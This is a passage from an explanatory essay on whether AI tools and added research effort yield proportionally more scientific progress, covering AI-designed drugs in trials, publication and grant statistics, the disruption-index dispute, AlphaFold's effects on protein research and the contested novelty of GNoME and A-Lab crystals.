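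Others argue that companies have used up the easy targets. Scannell and Bosley object that this explanation is usually circular, because people judge how easy a target was by how cheaply someone found a drug for it. The old discoveries may also have been harder than the explanation implies. Their own account is a version of the same idea, in which good tests run out instead of easy targets. Riccaboni (2012), in *Is There a Productivity Crisis in Pharmaceutical R&D?*, emphasises a change in the mix of projects. If companies move towards diseases where drugs fail more often, the average success rate falls even if research on each disease is as productive as before.

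In all these explanations, human trials remain the expensive step. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* (2026) puts the industry's yearly spending on them at about $140 billion. It also reports that regulators approve about 12 percent of drug candidates, a rate that has changed little in decades, so companies develop about eight candidates for each approval. Even if laboratory screening were free, they would still have to pay for the trials of the seven that fail.

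### AI-designed drugs in human trials

AI companies now use machine learning to choose targets, design molecules and predict how those molecules will behave. The early work has become faster. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites 22 candidates from Insilico Medicine that each took 12 to 18 months from the start of the project to the choice of a molecule for preclinical work, compared with a typical two and a half to four years. However, there is no agreed definition of an AI-discovered drug, so success rates depend partly on which drugs people include.

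A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials. Phase I mainly tests safety in a small group, Phase II gives the first real evidence of whether the drug works, and Phase III tests it in more patients. The most cited figures on AI-designed drugs come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), an analysis of companies founded around AI. Roland compared small companies' AI programmes with other programmes at companies of similar size over the most recent three years. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a later figure for Phase II. The sample sizes in the first and third rows come from the 2026 review *Redefining drug discovery* and from BioSpace.

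| Phase and source | AI sample | AI success rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, 2024 analysis | 24 molecules, of which 21 succeeded | 88% | 40–65% historically |
| I, Roland | Small, vetted group | 75% | Substantially lower at similar companies |
| II, 2024 analysis and BioSpace | 10 trials | 40% | About 40% historically, or 29% in recent industry data |
| II, Roland | Small, vetted group | On par | Similar companies |
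| II, PYMNTS | "Limited clinical data" | 45% | 29% across the industry |
| III, Roland | Too few to analyse | – | – |

With 21 successes out of 24 in Phase I, the underlying success rate is plausibly between about 68 and 97 percent, which is still above the historical range. Four successes in ten Phase II trials are compatible with a rate between about 12 and 74 percent, so a large advantage and a disadvantage are both possible. Whether the observed 40 percent is an improvement depends on the industry average used.

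*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, another 2026 review, suggests why results differ between the phases. Phase I depends mostly on the molecule, which has to be safe and reach the right part of the body, and AI appears to be good at designing such molecules. Phase II depends on whether the target matters in the disease. Similarly, in the 1990s, better laboratory tests reduced failures from poor absorption without making more drugs effective. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection from the chemist Andreas Bender and his colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and on types of molecule that rarely cause safety problems, so they might have done well in Phase I anyway.

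Roland fairly argues in AI's favour that if it merely pushed weak drugs through Phase I, more of them would fail in Phase II, and his data show no such increase. If the Phase I success rate rose from 50 to 75 percent and the later rates stayed the same, the same number of candidates would yield 50 percent more approved drugs. But each approved drug would still require as many Phase II and Phase III trials as before.

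The most advanced drug for which AI both found the target and designed the molecule is Insilico's rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs. In a Phase IIa trial with 71 patients at 21 Chinese sites, patients' lung capacity improved more at higher doses, according to results Insilico published in 2025. Singh's *AI in drug discovery* (2026) calls the result promising but says it needs to be confirmed in larger groups. A Phase III trial began in September 2026, and City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) reports that it will treat 320 patients at 47 sites for 52 weeks and run until the end of 2029.

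Other candidates have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify the target for its drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug did not get beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). *AI in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review of clinical failures, reports that Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy and that Exscientia stopped a programme after a competitor's data suggested that the approach worked poorly.

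As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval was zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027, but its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and people dispute whether it counts as AI-discovered. Insilico's co-chief executive, Ren Feng, told City News Service that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate, mainly because too few have completed late-stage trials. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review that Bender led and Jack Scannell co-wrote, finds that clinically meaningful improvements are still lacking. It distinguishes between finding a molecule that binds to a protein and finding a drug, which must meet many more requirements.

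Some companies are now trying to better predict what happens in patients. The start-up BioinvestGPT simulates trials on virtual patients, and in July 2026 it gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials before the results were known. KSL reports that it got five of the first six right, failing to predict the failure of a Novartis heart drug. Someone tossing a coin for each result would do at least that well about one time in nine.

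## Published science: careers, grants and growing fields

Most research ends in a paper, and there is no equivalent of a clinical trial to settle how good the paper was. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *Could AI slow science?* that the rate of scientific publication rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015. Whether more papers bring more important ones depends on whether we look at one scientist's career, research grants or a whole field.

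### A scientist who writes more papers

The psychologist Dean Simonton proposed the equal-odds rule, under which a scientist's hits rise in proportion to the number of papers. Sinatra and colleagues tested a related idea in 2016 on a large set of citation data and found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their papers. In a career of 50 papers, for example, the first and the last each have a 2 percent chance of being the most cited. If scientists got better with practice, the most-cited paper would tend to come late, and if they ran out of ideas, it would tend to come early. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found the same pattern in other creative careers. People's best work therefore tends to come in their busiest years, because those years contain the most papers.

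Some scientists' papers consistently do better than others'. To account for this, Sinatra and colleagues wrote the impact of a paper as a product:

impact = Q · p

Q is a personal factor that stays the same throughout a career. The other factor, p, is luck, which varies from paper to paper but has the same distribution for everyone in the field. *Author Impact* (2020) explains that Q is estimated by averaging the logarithms of the citations to all of a scientist's papers, subtracting the average logarithm of p and converting the result back from logarithms. A single hit has little effect on the estimate. If a scientist has 50 papers with ten citations each, and one of them gets 1,000 citations instead, the estimate of Q rises by only about 10 percent.

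In this model, a scientist who starts writing ten times as many papers gets ten times as many hits, provided Q stays the same. The table shows how much this result depends on that condition. It assumes that the natural logarithm of p is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and counts as hits the papers that would have been in the top 5 percent at the original Q.

| Papers | Q | Expected hits | Typical impact of the best paper |
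|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Original | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | Original | 10 | 2.4 |
| 200 | Half | About 2 | 1.2 |
| 20 | Double | 3.4 | 2 |

If faster writing halves Q, the 200 papers produce about two hits instead of ten. The same scientist would have had more hits by writing the original 20 papers with twice the Q.

The data on careers don't show that Q would stay the same. The test only compares papers by the same person, so the best paper would still fall at random within each career even if people who wrote ten times as many papers wrote ones a tenth as good.

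A correlation across scientists between papers and hits doesn't settle the question either. Prolific scientists may have more hits because they have better ideas, which also make papers easier to write. Or the hits may come first and attract money and students, who help to write more papers. In either case, an average scientist whose employer demanded ten times as many papers wouldn't have more hits as a result. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such demands make people avoid risky work. They cite Rzhetsky and colleagues, who found that biomedical researchers concentrate too much, and increasingly, on molecules that the field already considers important.

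There is also some doubt about what Q measures. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on talent. In its model, scientists writing a paper cite a few papers at random and copy some of the references they find there. An extended version of the model could produce the same differences between careers. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) keeps the personal factor but lets it rise for a while during a career. Presumably it can also fall, for example when someone starts to write much faster.

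### A researcher with a larger grant

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, compared researchers who had different amounts of money. They studied 374 Canadian university researchers who held operating grants from the country's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, awarded in 2002. For each measure of impact they fitted the equation

impact = a · (funding)^b

The exponent b is an elasticity and works like λ, so impact rises in proportion to funding when b = 1.

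| Measure of impact, 2003–2006 | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Citations to those papers | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations to the best paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Number of highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

Fortin and Currie conclude that impact generally rises more slowly than funding, but only seven of the twelve exponents are clearly below 1, and none of those for total citations is. The evidence for diminishing returns looks strongest for highly cited papers, where an exponent of 0.22 means that researchers with ten times the funding have only 1.7 times as many such papers. But many researchers will have no highly cited papers in a four-year period, and zero has no logarithm, so these estimates depend on how the analysis treats the zeros.

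The results make sense if research is a series of draws. Fortin and Currie estimate that the best paper by a researcher with twice the average grant gets 58 percent more citations than the best paper by one with an average grant. But it gets, on average, 14 percent fewer citations than the best paper by either of two researchers who each have an average grant. Together, those two also produce 20 percent more highly cited papers than the researcher with the larger grant.

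Grant committees favour researchers they expect to do well, so part of the link between money and impact is probably due to the researchers rather than the money. That would make the true returns even lower. But many researchers had funding that was missing from the study's data, and such gaps tend to make the link look weaker than it is. A cleaner test would use funding that researchers received by chance, for instance through a quirk in the funding rules.

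Fortin and Currie followed the same researchers over time, which controls for lasting differences in ability. Researchers whose grants grew from one four-year period to the next did not, on average, publish more. Their earlier impact was the best predictor of their later impact, regardless of how their funding had changed. This also fits a stable personal factor like Q, although four years may be too short for extra funding to lead to published papers.

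If one researcher makes poor use of a second grant, a funder can give it to someone else. Total output then rises in proportion to spending as long as there are equally good people to fund. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* gives the arguments for concentrating money instead: a few scientists produce far more than the rest, past performance predicts future performance, and small grants can't pay for a telescope or a particle accelerator.

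### Why large fields keep citing the same papers

Funding more researchers also makes their field larger, and new papers are less likely to get noticed in a large field. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of the citations. When it published 100,000 a year, the top 1 percent received 16.7 percent. The share going to the less-cited half fell from 43.7 percent to slightly above 20 percent.

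The most-cited papers change less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans ranked the 50 most-cited papers in each field and compared the ranking with the next year's. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

Chu and Evans attribute this to readers' limited attention. People who face more papers than they can consider rely on the ones they already know and judge new work by how it relates to those. Authors respond by presenting their work as an extension of famous papers and avoiding ideas that don't fit. New ideas also compete with one another, so none spreads through the whole field before the next ones arrive.

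In a field of 1,000 researchers who each write one paper and read 200 papers a year, the average paper has 200 readers, a fifth of the field. If the field grows to 100,000 such researchers, the average paper still has 200 readers, but they are 0.2 percent of the field, and two colleagues will seldom have read the same new paper. If instead the original 1,000 researchers each write ten papers a year and read no more than before, the average paper has 20 readers.

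The speed at which papers become highly cited fits this account. In small fields, a paper that reaches the most-cited 0.1 percent takes a median of nine years to get there, as readers pass it on to one another. In the largest fields, the few papers that reach that level get there in less than a year, so they cannot have spread gradually.

Chu and Evans concede that they cannot rule out other causes. They note in their supplement that a young field may try many approaches, settle on a fruitful one and then attract more people. But they find that field size has an effect beyond that of time. Scientists who entered a field when it was small also cite the famous papers more as it grows, which suggests that the number of papers changes how people read. Progress may still be happening within small specialties, which the study would miss because it used broad subjects.

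### Measuring disruption

Chu and Evans also used the disruption index, or CD index, which measures whether a paper replaces the work it builds on. Suppose that paper A cites two older papers, X and Y. Over the next five years, six papers cite A but neither of the older ones, two cite A together with X or Y, and twelve cite X or Y but not A. If we call these numbers F, B and R, the index is

(F − B) / (F + B + R) = (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 12) = 0.2

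The index is 1 if later papers cite A but none cites its sources, X and Y. It is −1 if every later paper that cites any of the three cites A together with X or Y.

In this table, the shares are Chu and Evans's estimates, and multiplying them by the size of the field gives the numbers.

| Papers per year in the field | Share with a positive index | Number | Share in the top 5 percent for disruption | Number |
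|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 490 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 2,700 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 13,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

As the number of papers in a field grows, the share that are highly disruptive falls steeply, but their number still rises. Going from 1,000 papers to 10,000 gives about four times as many highly disruptive ones, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 gives less than twice as many. If we read these figures as a duplication parameter λ, it drops from about 0.6 to about 0.2. But they compare different fields and years, so they don't show what would happen to a single field that suddenly grew.

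Park, Leahey and Funk made the index famous in 2023 with a study in *Nature* of 25 million papers and 3.9 million patents. *Pandora's Box* (2023) summarises the data. The average index of papers fell by around 90 percent between 1945 and 2010, to close to zero (Curry and Waltman, *Disruption eruption*, 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor say the number of breakthroughs stayed roughly constant while the number of papers grew exponentially. If they are right, the extra papers brought almost no extra breakthroughs of the kind the index detects.

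### Missing references and the dispute over the decline

When a database has lost a paper's reference list, the paper scores as highly disruptive on the index. Without a record that A cites X and Y, all eight papers that cite A appear to cite none of its sources, so A's index rises from 0.2 to 8/8, or 1. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found that a bug in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with an index of exactly 1 from the charts of Park, Leahey and Funk, although their averages included those papers. Holst and colleagues looked up 100 papers that a similar database listed with an index of 1 and no references, and found that 93 did have references.

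Such records were more common for older papers. When Holst and colleagues removed all papers with an index of 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank for patents. They also shuffled the citations at random, keeping each paper's number of references and citations, and the average index fell much as it had in the real data.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics' own database was worse. About 20 percent of the works they could check in it were not research. It included millions of editorials and letters, as well as 26 Dr. Seuss books, none of which would be expected to have references. When Park and colleagues excluded everything without references from that database, they still found that the average paper dropped by 15.5 percentile points in disruptiveness between 1945 and 2010. When they applied the critics'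 statistical adjustment to their own data, the index fell by 0.082, nearly the gap between an average paper and a Nobel winner's.

Both sides can be partly right, because an average and a ranking measure different things. The 972,161 hidden papers are 4.3 percent of the sample and add 0.043 to the average index. Park and colleagues put that average at 0.040, so the other 96 percent of papers add roughly nothing to it. A modest change in the share of faulty records could therefore produce most of the 90 percent fall. The drop in ranking does not depend on these records, but it can look large when little has changed, because most papers have an index very near zero. An increase of 0.082 is enough to lift a paper from the middle of the ranking to the 93rd percentile.

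INSEAD, Park's business school, reports that *Nature* published the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026. By then the critics had changed their title to the more modest claim that dataset artefacts "can partially drive" the decline. Their university in Brussels, VUB (2026), still says that almost all of the decline disappears after the correction, but adds that this doesn't show that science is becoming more groundbreaking. Curry and Waltman consider the dispute unsettled. They blame much of the confusion on the original database, which its owner does not allow researchers to share.

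### The index in a growing literature

Even with perfect records, the index would have a problem that Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, call citation inflation. As more papers appear, more of them can cite A's sources without citing A. If R in the example grew from 12 to 92 and nothing else changed, A's index would fall from 0.2 to 0.04.

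*Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) reports that the ratio of F + B to R fell from 0.60 in 1945 to 0.03 in 2019, which shows how strong this effect could be. A paper's index is highest when nobody who cites it also cites its sources. That maximum would be 0.6/1.6, or about 0.38, for a paper with the 1945 ratio and about 0.03 for one with the 2019 ratio, a fall of more than 90 percent.

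Park and colleagues answer this with a version of the index that leaves out R. It still declines in the real citations but stays flat when they shuffle the citations. The flat line is weak evidence, however, because hardly anyone cites both a paper and one of its sources after shuffling. This version is therefore close to 1 in every year and would not change if reference lists got longer. In real citations, longer lists make people who cite A more likely to cite X too. Park and colleagues do adjust for changing citation practices in their regressions. But *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025), which finds the evidence of citation inflation convincing, warns that adjusting for the length of reference lists could also remove part of a real effect.

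Some studies suggest that disruption has risen rather than fallen. The Economist reports that Petersen and colleagues found signs of an increase between 2005 and 2015. For patents, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* cites work by Macher and colleagues, who restored missing citations and found that disruption had increased in several fields close to information technology.

Park and colleagues count nearly 100 studies that find a decline. Many of them are listed in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory that the three wrote with others. The studies are not all independent, because those that use the same index can share its faults, but some use the text of documents or the turnover of leading firms instead of citations. Others find rising disruption in young fields such as AI, so the measure does not seem bound to fall. Li, Tessone and Zeng found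 in a 2024 study, also on the list, that more productive scientists tend to produce less disruptive work. If so, the equal-odds rule may hold for citations but not for novelty.

If disruption did decline, the growing number of papers need not be the reason. Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative* describes a study of 12.5 million careers in which scientists became less likely to produce disruptive work as they aged. Months later, Physics World's *Experienced scientists produce more persistently disruptive research, finds study* (2026) reported a challenge to that explanation. Both depend on measures of disruption, and *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) rejects the best known of them. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the index doesn't rate the paper on AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as disruptive.

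### Titles and Nobel prizes

The information scientist Staša Milojević measured the breadth of science without the index, by counting the distinct phrases in the titles of equal-sized batches of papers. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the count rose until the early 2000s and then stagnated. Because the batches are equal in size, this means that a given number of papers no longer covers more ground than before. Science as a whole could still be covering new ground. Titles are also a rough guide, since authors can describe a new idea in old words.

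Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the scientists rated the early discoveries in physics, chemistry and medicine about as highly as the later ones, although far more people were doing research by the 1980s. This is good evidence that the importance of the best discoveries did not grow in proportion to research effort.

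The survey is weaker evidence of how many important discoveries there were. The number of prizes hardly changes from decade to decade, so if ten times as many discoveries had deserved one, most would have gone without and the survey would have missed them. When very good results are rare, the best result also improves only slowly as the number of attempts grows. There is no Nobel prize for computer science, so the survey leaves out much of what was new.

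### Why a scientist can gain when the field does not

The case for proportional returns is strongest for individual careers, as long as the extra papers are as good as the earlier ones. Giving the same person a larger grant usually brings a less than proportional gain. For whole fields, the evidence is against proportional returns, though the disruption index is too unreliable to measure the shortfall.

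A scientist who writes more papers can get proportionally more of them read and used, even if the field as a whole gains much less, because scientists compete for the same readers. Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists who each write two papers a year, and its readers take up only 50 new papers a year. If all papers are equally good, each scientist can expect to have 0.05 papers taken up a year. A scientist who writes 20 papers while everyone else still writes two can expect almost 0.5, nearly ten times as many. If all 1,000 scientists write 20 papers, each can again expect only 0.05, and the field still takes up 50.

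The scientist's tenfold gain in the example comes almost entirely from attention that colleagues would otherwise have received. Career data cannot show this because they count citations, not what the field would have done without a paper. Someone who finds a cure, or a method that works for everyone, adds to what the field knows as well as taking attention from others. The 50 papers could also be better if readers chose them from 20,000 instead of 2,000, but someone would have to search ten times as many papers to find the best ones.

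## Protein structures and new materials: one research step automated

By 2020, after 50 years of experiments, scientists had solved about 170,000 protein structures, according to Iyer in *Does AI speed up research?*. That total counts some proteins more than once. By 2022, AlphaFold, a system built by Google DeepMind, had predicted more than 200 million structures, which anyone could download from a free database. In 2023, another DeepMind system, GNoME, proposed 2.2 million new crystals. Each system made one kind of output suddenly plentiful but left the other steps of research largely unchanged.

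### Testing AlphaFold before its release

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the chain cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*). As a result, fewer than one known protein in a thousand has had its shape found by experiment.

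Since 1994 a competition called CASP has tested methods for predicting a protein's shape from its chain of amino acids. Every two years the organisers collect predictions for proteins whose structures other scientists have solved but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. The main score, out of 100, is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction puts close enough to their true positions. Assessors treated a score of 90 as equal in accuracy to an experiment. The winning team's average rarely exceeded 40 until 2016. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2, the version people now usually mean by the name, scored nearly 90 in 2020.

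DeepMind released the program and a database of 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021, and expanded the database to almost every known protein a year later. Each prediction includes a score from 0 to 100 for every amino acid, which estimates how accurately the program has placed it. In tests on structures outside the program's training data, these scores correlated strongly with actual accuracy. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) reports that researchers often treat predictions scoring above 70 as comparable to experimental results.

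AlphaFold's predictions can be wrong even when its confidence score is high. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predictions with experimental structures, in which about 10 percent of the amino acids with very high confidence scores were meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold also tends to predict a protein's default shape, but biologists often want to know its shape when bound to a drug or another protein.

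### Did laboratories solve more structures?

Scientists deposit the structures they solve in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Hill and Stein found that the rate of deposits hardly changed after AlphaFold's release. More than 60 percent of the structures deposited near the end of the study period, in early 2024, came from data collected after the release, so laboratories weren't just finishing old projects.

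Laboratories used AlphaFold's predictions to help determine protein structures. In X-ray crystallography, scientists grow a crystal of the protein, scatter X-rays off it and work back from the pattern to the shape. The pattern lacks some of the information they need, so they usually start from the known structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, they used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no solved relative than for those with one. By early 2024 the gap was less than ten points, and more than half of the starting structures for proteins with no solved relative were AlphaFold predictions.

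Working back from the pattern is only the last stage. Researchers first have to produce the protein in cells, purify it and crystallise it. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, report that a large American programme completed structures for fewer than 3 percent of the proteins it selected. AlphaFold helps little with these earlier stages, which probably explains why the total barely changed.

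Two other studies report large increases, but they compare some researchers or proteins with others. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers whose work builds on AlphaFold deposited 45 to 49 percent more structures. The Innovation Growth Lab, which published the study, had support from Google DeepMind but kept control of the method. Sun and colleagues found that 20.5 percent of the structures deposited in 2024 were linked to papers citing AlphaFold. If the laboratories behind those structures produced 47 percent more than they otherwise would have, the whole archive grew about 7 percent faster, which would be hard to see in the totals. Even 7 percent may be too high, because productive laboratories may have adopted AlphaFold sooner.

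Mohnen and Gans compared 530,495 proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. They estimate that full coverage raised a protein's deposits by 41 percent. Laboratories could produce this effect without increasing total deposits by moving from badly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones. But Hill and Stein found that the average confidence score of the proteins laboratories chose fell slightly, so the two studies are hard to reconcile.

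### Familiar and unfamiliar proteins

The studies also disagree about novelty. Sun and colleagues counted a structure as novel if the archive had held no structure from the same group of similar proteins a year earlier. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year but stopped falling after AlphaFold's release. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend. Mohnen and Gans found that deposits on proteins already in the archive rose by 64 percent with full coverage, while first structures of unsolved proteins did not rise. Structures with new kinds of fold became less common, and those showing a known protein in a new shape or bound to another molecule became more common.

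These findings are partly compatible, because a share can stop falling without rising. But Sun and colleagues found the change mainly among proteins with confident predictions, the same group in which Mohnen and Gans found no increase in first structures. The 4.4-point figure is based on the assumption that the decline would otherwise have continued in a straight line. Neither study shows that the share of unfamiliar proteins is higher than it was before AlphaFold.

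Quality is less of a concern. Structures linked to AlphaFold fit their experimental data worse than others, but Sun and colleagues found that the difference disappeared when they compared structures with equally sharp data. Scientists seem to use AlphaFold on harder cases.

### Papers, patents and drug tests

To look beyond structural biology, Hill and Stein used a database in which expert curators link papers to about 547,000 important proteins, and left out papers that only report a structure. Around 8 percent of these proteins already had an experimental structure, so AlphaFold added little to what was known about them. Hill and Stein compared them with the unsolved proteins, for which AlphaFold's predictions suddenly provided new information.

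| Outcome | Comparison | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers about a protein | Unsolved and solved proteins | +16 to 25% | Hill and Stein |
| Early drug tests on a protein | Unsolved and solved proteins | No clear change | Hill and Stein |
| Papers per researcher | AlphaFold users and other structural biologists | +2.5% | Ampudia Vicente and Richardson |
| Citations per paper | Papers building on AlphaFold and other papers | +28.9% | Ampudia Vicente and Richardson |
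| Chance of a patent citation | AlphaFold-linked papers or researchers and others | +22.6 to 34.2% | Ampudia Vicente and Richardson |
| Chance of a clinical citation | Papers building on AlphaFold and other papers | About double | Ampudia Vicente and Richardson |
| Chance of a clinical citation | AlphaFold users and other researchers | No clear change | Ampudia Vicente and Richardson |

The rise in papers about unsolved proteins is measured relative to papers about solved ones. Before AlphaFold, the average solved protein had 9 to 18 times as many papers as the average unsolved one, depending on how one counts papers that cover several proteins. Unsolved proteins therefore accounted for roughly 40 to 55 percent of the literature. The total number of papers rose by about a tenth if research on solved proteins continued as before, and not at all if biologists only switched from solved proteins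 to unsolved ones.

It is also unclear how much of the shift AlphaFold caused. By 2024 the relative increase had reached at least 35 percent, which would mean that about a quarter of that year's papers on unsolved proteins were extra. Yet only 2 or 3 percent of those papers cite AlphaFold. Hill and Stein suspect that many users don't cite it, and they note that papers on unsolved proteins cite it about 50 percent more often than papers on solved ones. That suggests AlphaFold had some effect, but perhaps a smaller one than the 35 percent increase implies.

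The patent and clinical figures are correlations, and Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found similar patent increases for other recent advances in structural biology. A paper that cites the newest method in its field tends to attract attention anyway.

Hill and Stein found no clear increase over three years in early drug tests on proteins whose structures had newly become available, though the estimate is imprecise and companies keep many of their tests private. They think this is probably because knowing a protein's shape isn't enough. Before anyone pays for drug tests, biologists have to show what the protein does in a disease, which takes experiments on cells and animals. Papers on how these proteins relate to disease have increased, so drug tests may follow. Hill and Stein doubt the other explanation, that scientists had already solved the structures of the proteins worth targeting. They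 cite an estimate that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins and that approved drugs target only about 15 percent of them.

### What "stable" means for GNoME's crystals

GNoME searches for inorganic crystals, the class of solids that includes many battery and semiconductor materials. Its results are public, and other chemists have checked some of them. MIT disowned a 2024 working paper that claimed large gains from AI in materials research, so it is not evidence.

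A crystal is "stable" in this work if no mixture of other known substances with the same overall composition has lower energy. Suppose elements A and B form a compound AB with an energy of −1.0 per atom relative to the pure elements. The atoms in a proposed crystal, A₃B, could instead form a mixture with half the atoms in pure A and half in AB, which has an average energy of −0.5 per atom. A₃B is stable if its energy is −0.6, but at −0.4 it would tend to break down into the mixture. Materials scientists call the set of lowest-energy options the convex hull.

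Whether a crystal counts as stable depends on which competing materials are known. If someone later finds A₂B with an energy of −0.9, a mixture of A₂B and pure A reaches about −0.68, so A₃B at −0.6 no longer counts as stable. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), all 2.2 million crystals were stable relative to an existing database, but only 381,000 remained on the hull when they were also compared with one another. These displaced at least 5,000 entries that earlier databases had listed as stable.

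The energies are calculated for a temperature of absolute zero. A chemist can't learn from them how to make the crystal, or whether it conducts electricity or has any other useful property. A substance that fails the test can still be useful. Diamond, for example, is slightly less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure.

### Does the 0.2 percent figure count failures?

Writers often say that experiments have confirmed less than 0.2 percent of GNoME's stable crystals. In *AI当“科研搭子”，你真的放心吗？*, Su (2026) repeats the figure without citing a source and includes a warning from the engineer Li Guojie that AI generates large numbers of plausible hypotheses, most of which cannot be verified.

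The 0.2 percent figure almost certainly comes from DeepMind's statement in 2023 that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the crystals, since 736 is 0.19 percent of 381,000. It counts the proposed crystals that chemists were making anyway. For nearly all of the other 99.8 percent, there is no sign that anyone tried to make them, so 0.2 percent is not a success rate. The 736 matches are mild evidence in GNoME's favour, because they show that some of the crystals it proposed exist.

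### Are the crystals new and useful?

Merchant and Cubuk (2023), in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, described the crystals as materials that could power future technologies. The experimental chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, objected that a compound becomes a material only when it does something useful. They found "scant evidence" of proposals that were at once credible, novel and useful.

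Ten entries drawn at random from the 384,870 in the published database all had structures listed in a catalogue of known crystals. With a sample this small, the true share of known structures in the whole database could be as low as about 70 percent. A known structure can also contain a new combination of elements, which chemists count as a new compound.

The more serious problem is how GNoME's calculations arrange the atoms. Zirconium and hafnium, for example, are so alike that in a real crystal they would almost certainly be mixed at random across the same positions. GNoME's calculations are for absolute zero and ignore this disorder, giving each element its own positions, so a minor variation on a known crystal can look like a new structure. Cheetham and Seshadri found signs of this across the database. More than a tenth of the entries contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium,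 which nobody could use in quantity.

The GNoME paper did suggest one use for some of its crystals, conducting lithium in batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri replied that many of these contain elements that let lithium move easily but break down at a battery's voltage. They still judged the approach sound because the proposed compositions were mostly believable. Silicon Republic reports that DeepMind stood by all its claims. By 2025, critics had made similar complaints about later projects by Microsoft and Meta, according to Nature.

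### The dispute over A-Lab

A long list of proposed crystals would be less of a problem if robots could make them. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reportedly made 41 of 58 target compounds (71 percent) in 17 days. According to Chemistry World, the chemist Robert Palgrave soon questioned the analysis, then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton in a fuller critique. Widdowson and Kurlin quote the critique's conclusion that "none of the materials produced by A-lab were new" and that most were misclassified.

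The A-Lab team responded in a correction to their paper (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Author Correction*). By "new," they wrote, they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, re-examined the X-ray patterns of the other 40 by hand and confirmed 36, or 63 percent of the 57 targets. The claim that these compounds were discoveries has not held up, but the claim that robots made dozens of intended compounds in under three weeks has held up fairly well, since reviewers checked the new analysis.

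How few of the A-Lab's products were new depends on how novelty is defined. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance*, a 2025 follow-up, reports an automated search of the catalogue of known crystals that took seconds. It found close geometric matches for all 43 A-Lab products considered, including partial successes, but only two had the same composition as their match.

### An answer or a list of candidates

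The biochemist Andrea Pauli had spent years trying to learn how a protein on zebrafish eggs recognises sperm. According to Hill and Stein, AlphaFold's predicted structure for another protein, Tmem81, led her team to suspect that Tmem81 forms a complex with two other sperm proteins, and that the egg protein binds to this complex. The team confirmed this with experiments and published it in 2024. Her laboratory could use the prediction immediately because it already had the question and the means to test an answer.

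Researchers have not put most predicted structures to use. Between 2017 and 2024, only 14 percent of the proteins in Hill and Stein's sample were linked to any paper other than structure papers, and that sample already favours important proteins. The gain from AlphaFold came from the minority of proteins that someone was studying or had reason to start studying, and the later experiments were a bottleneck that limited it.

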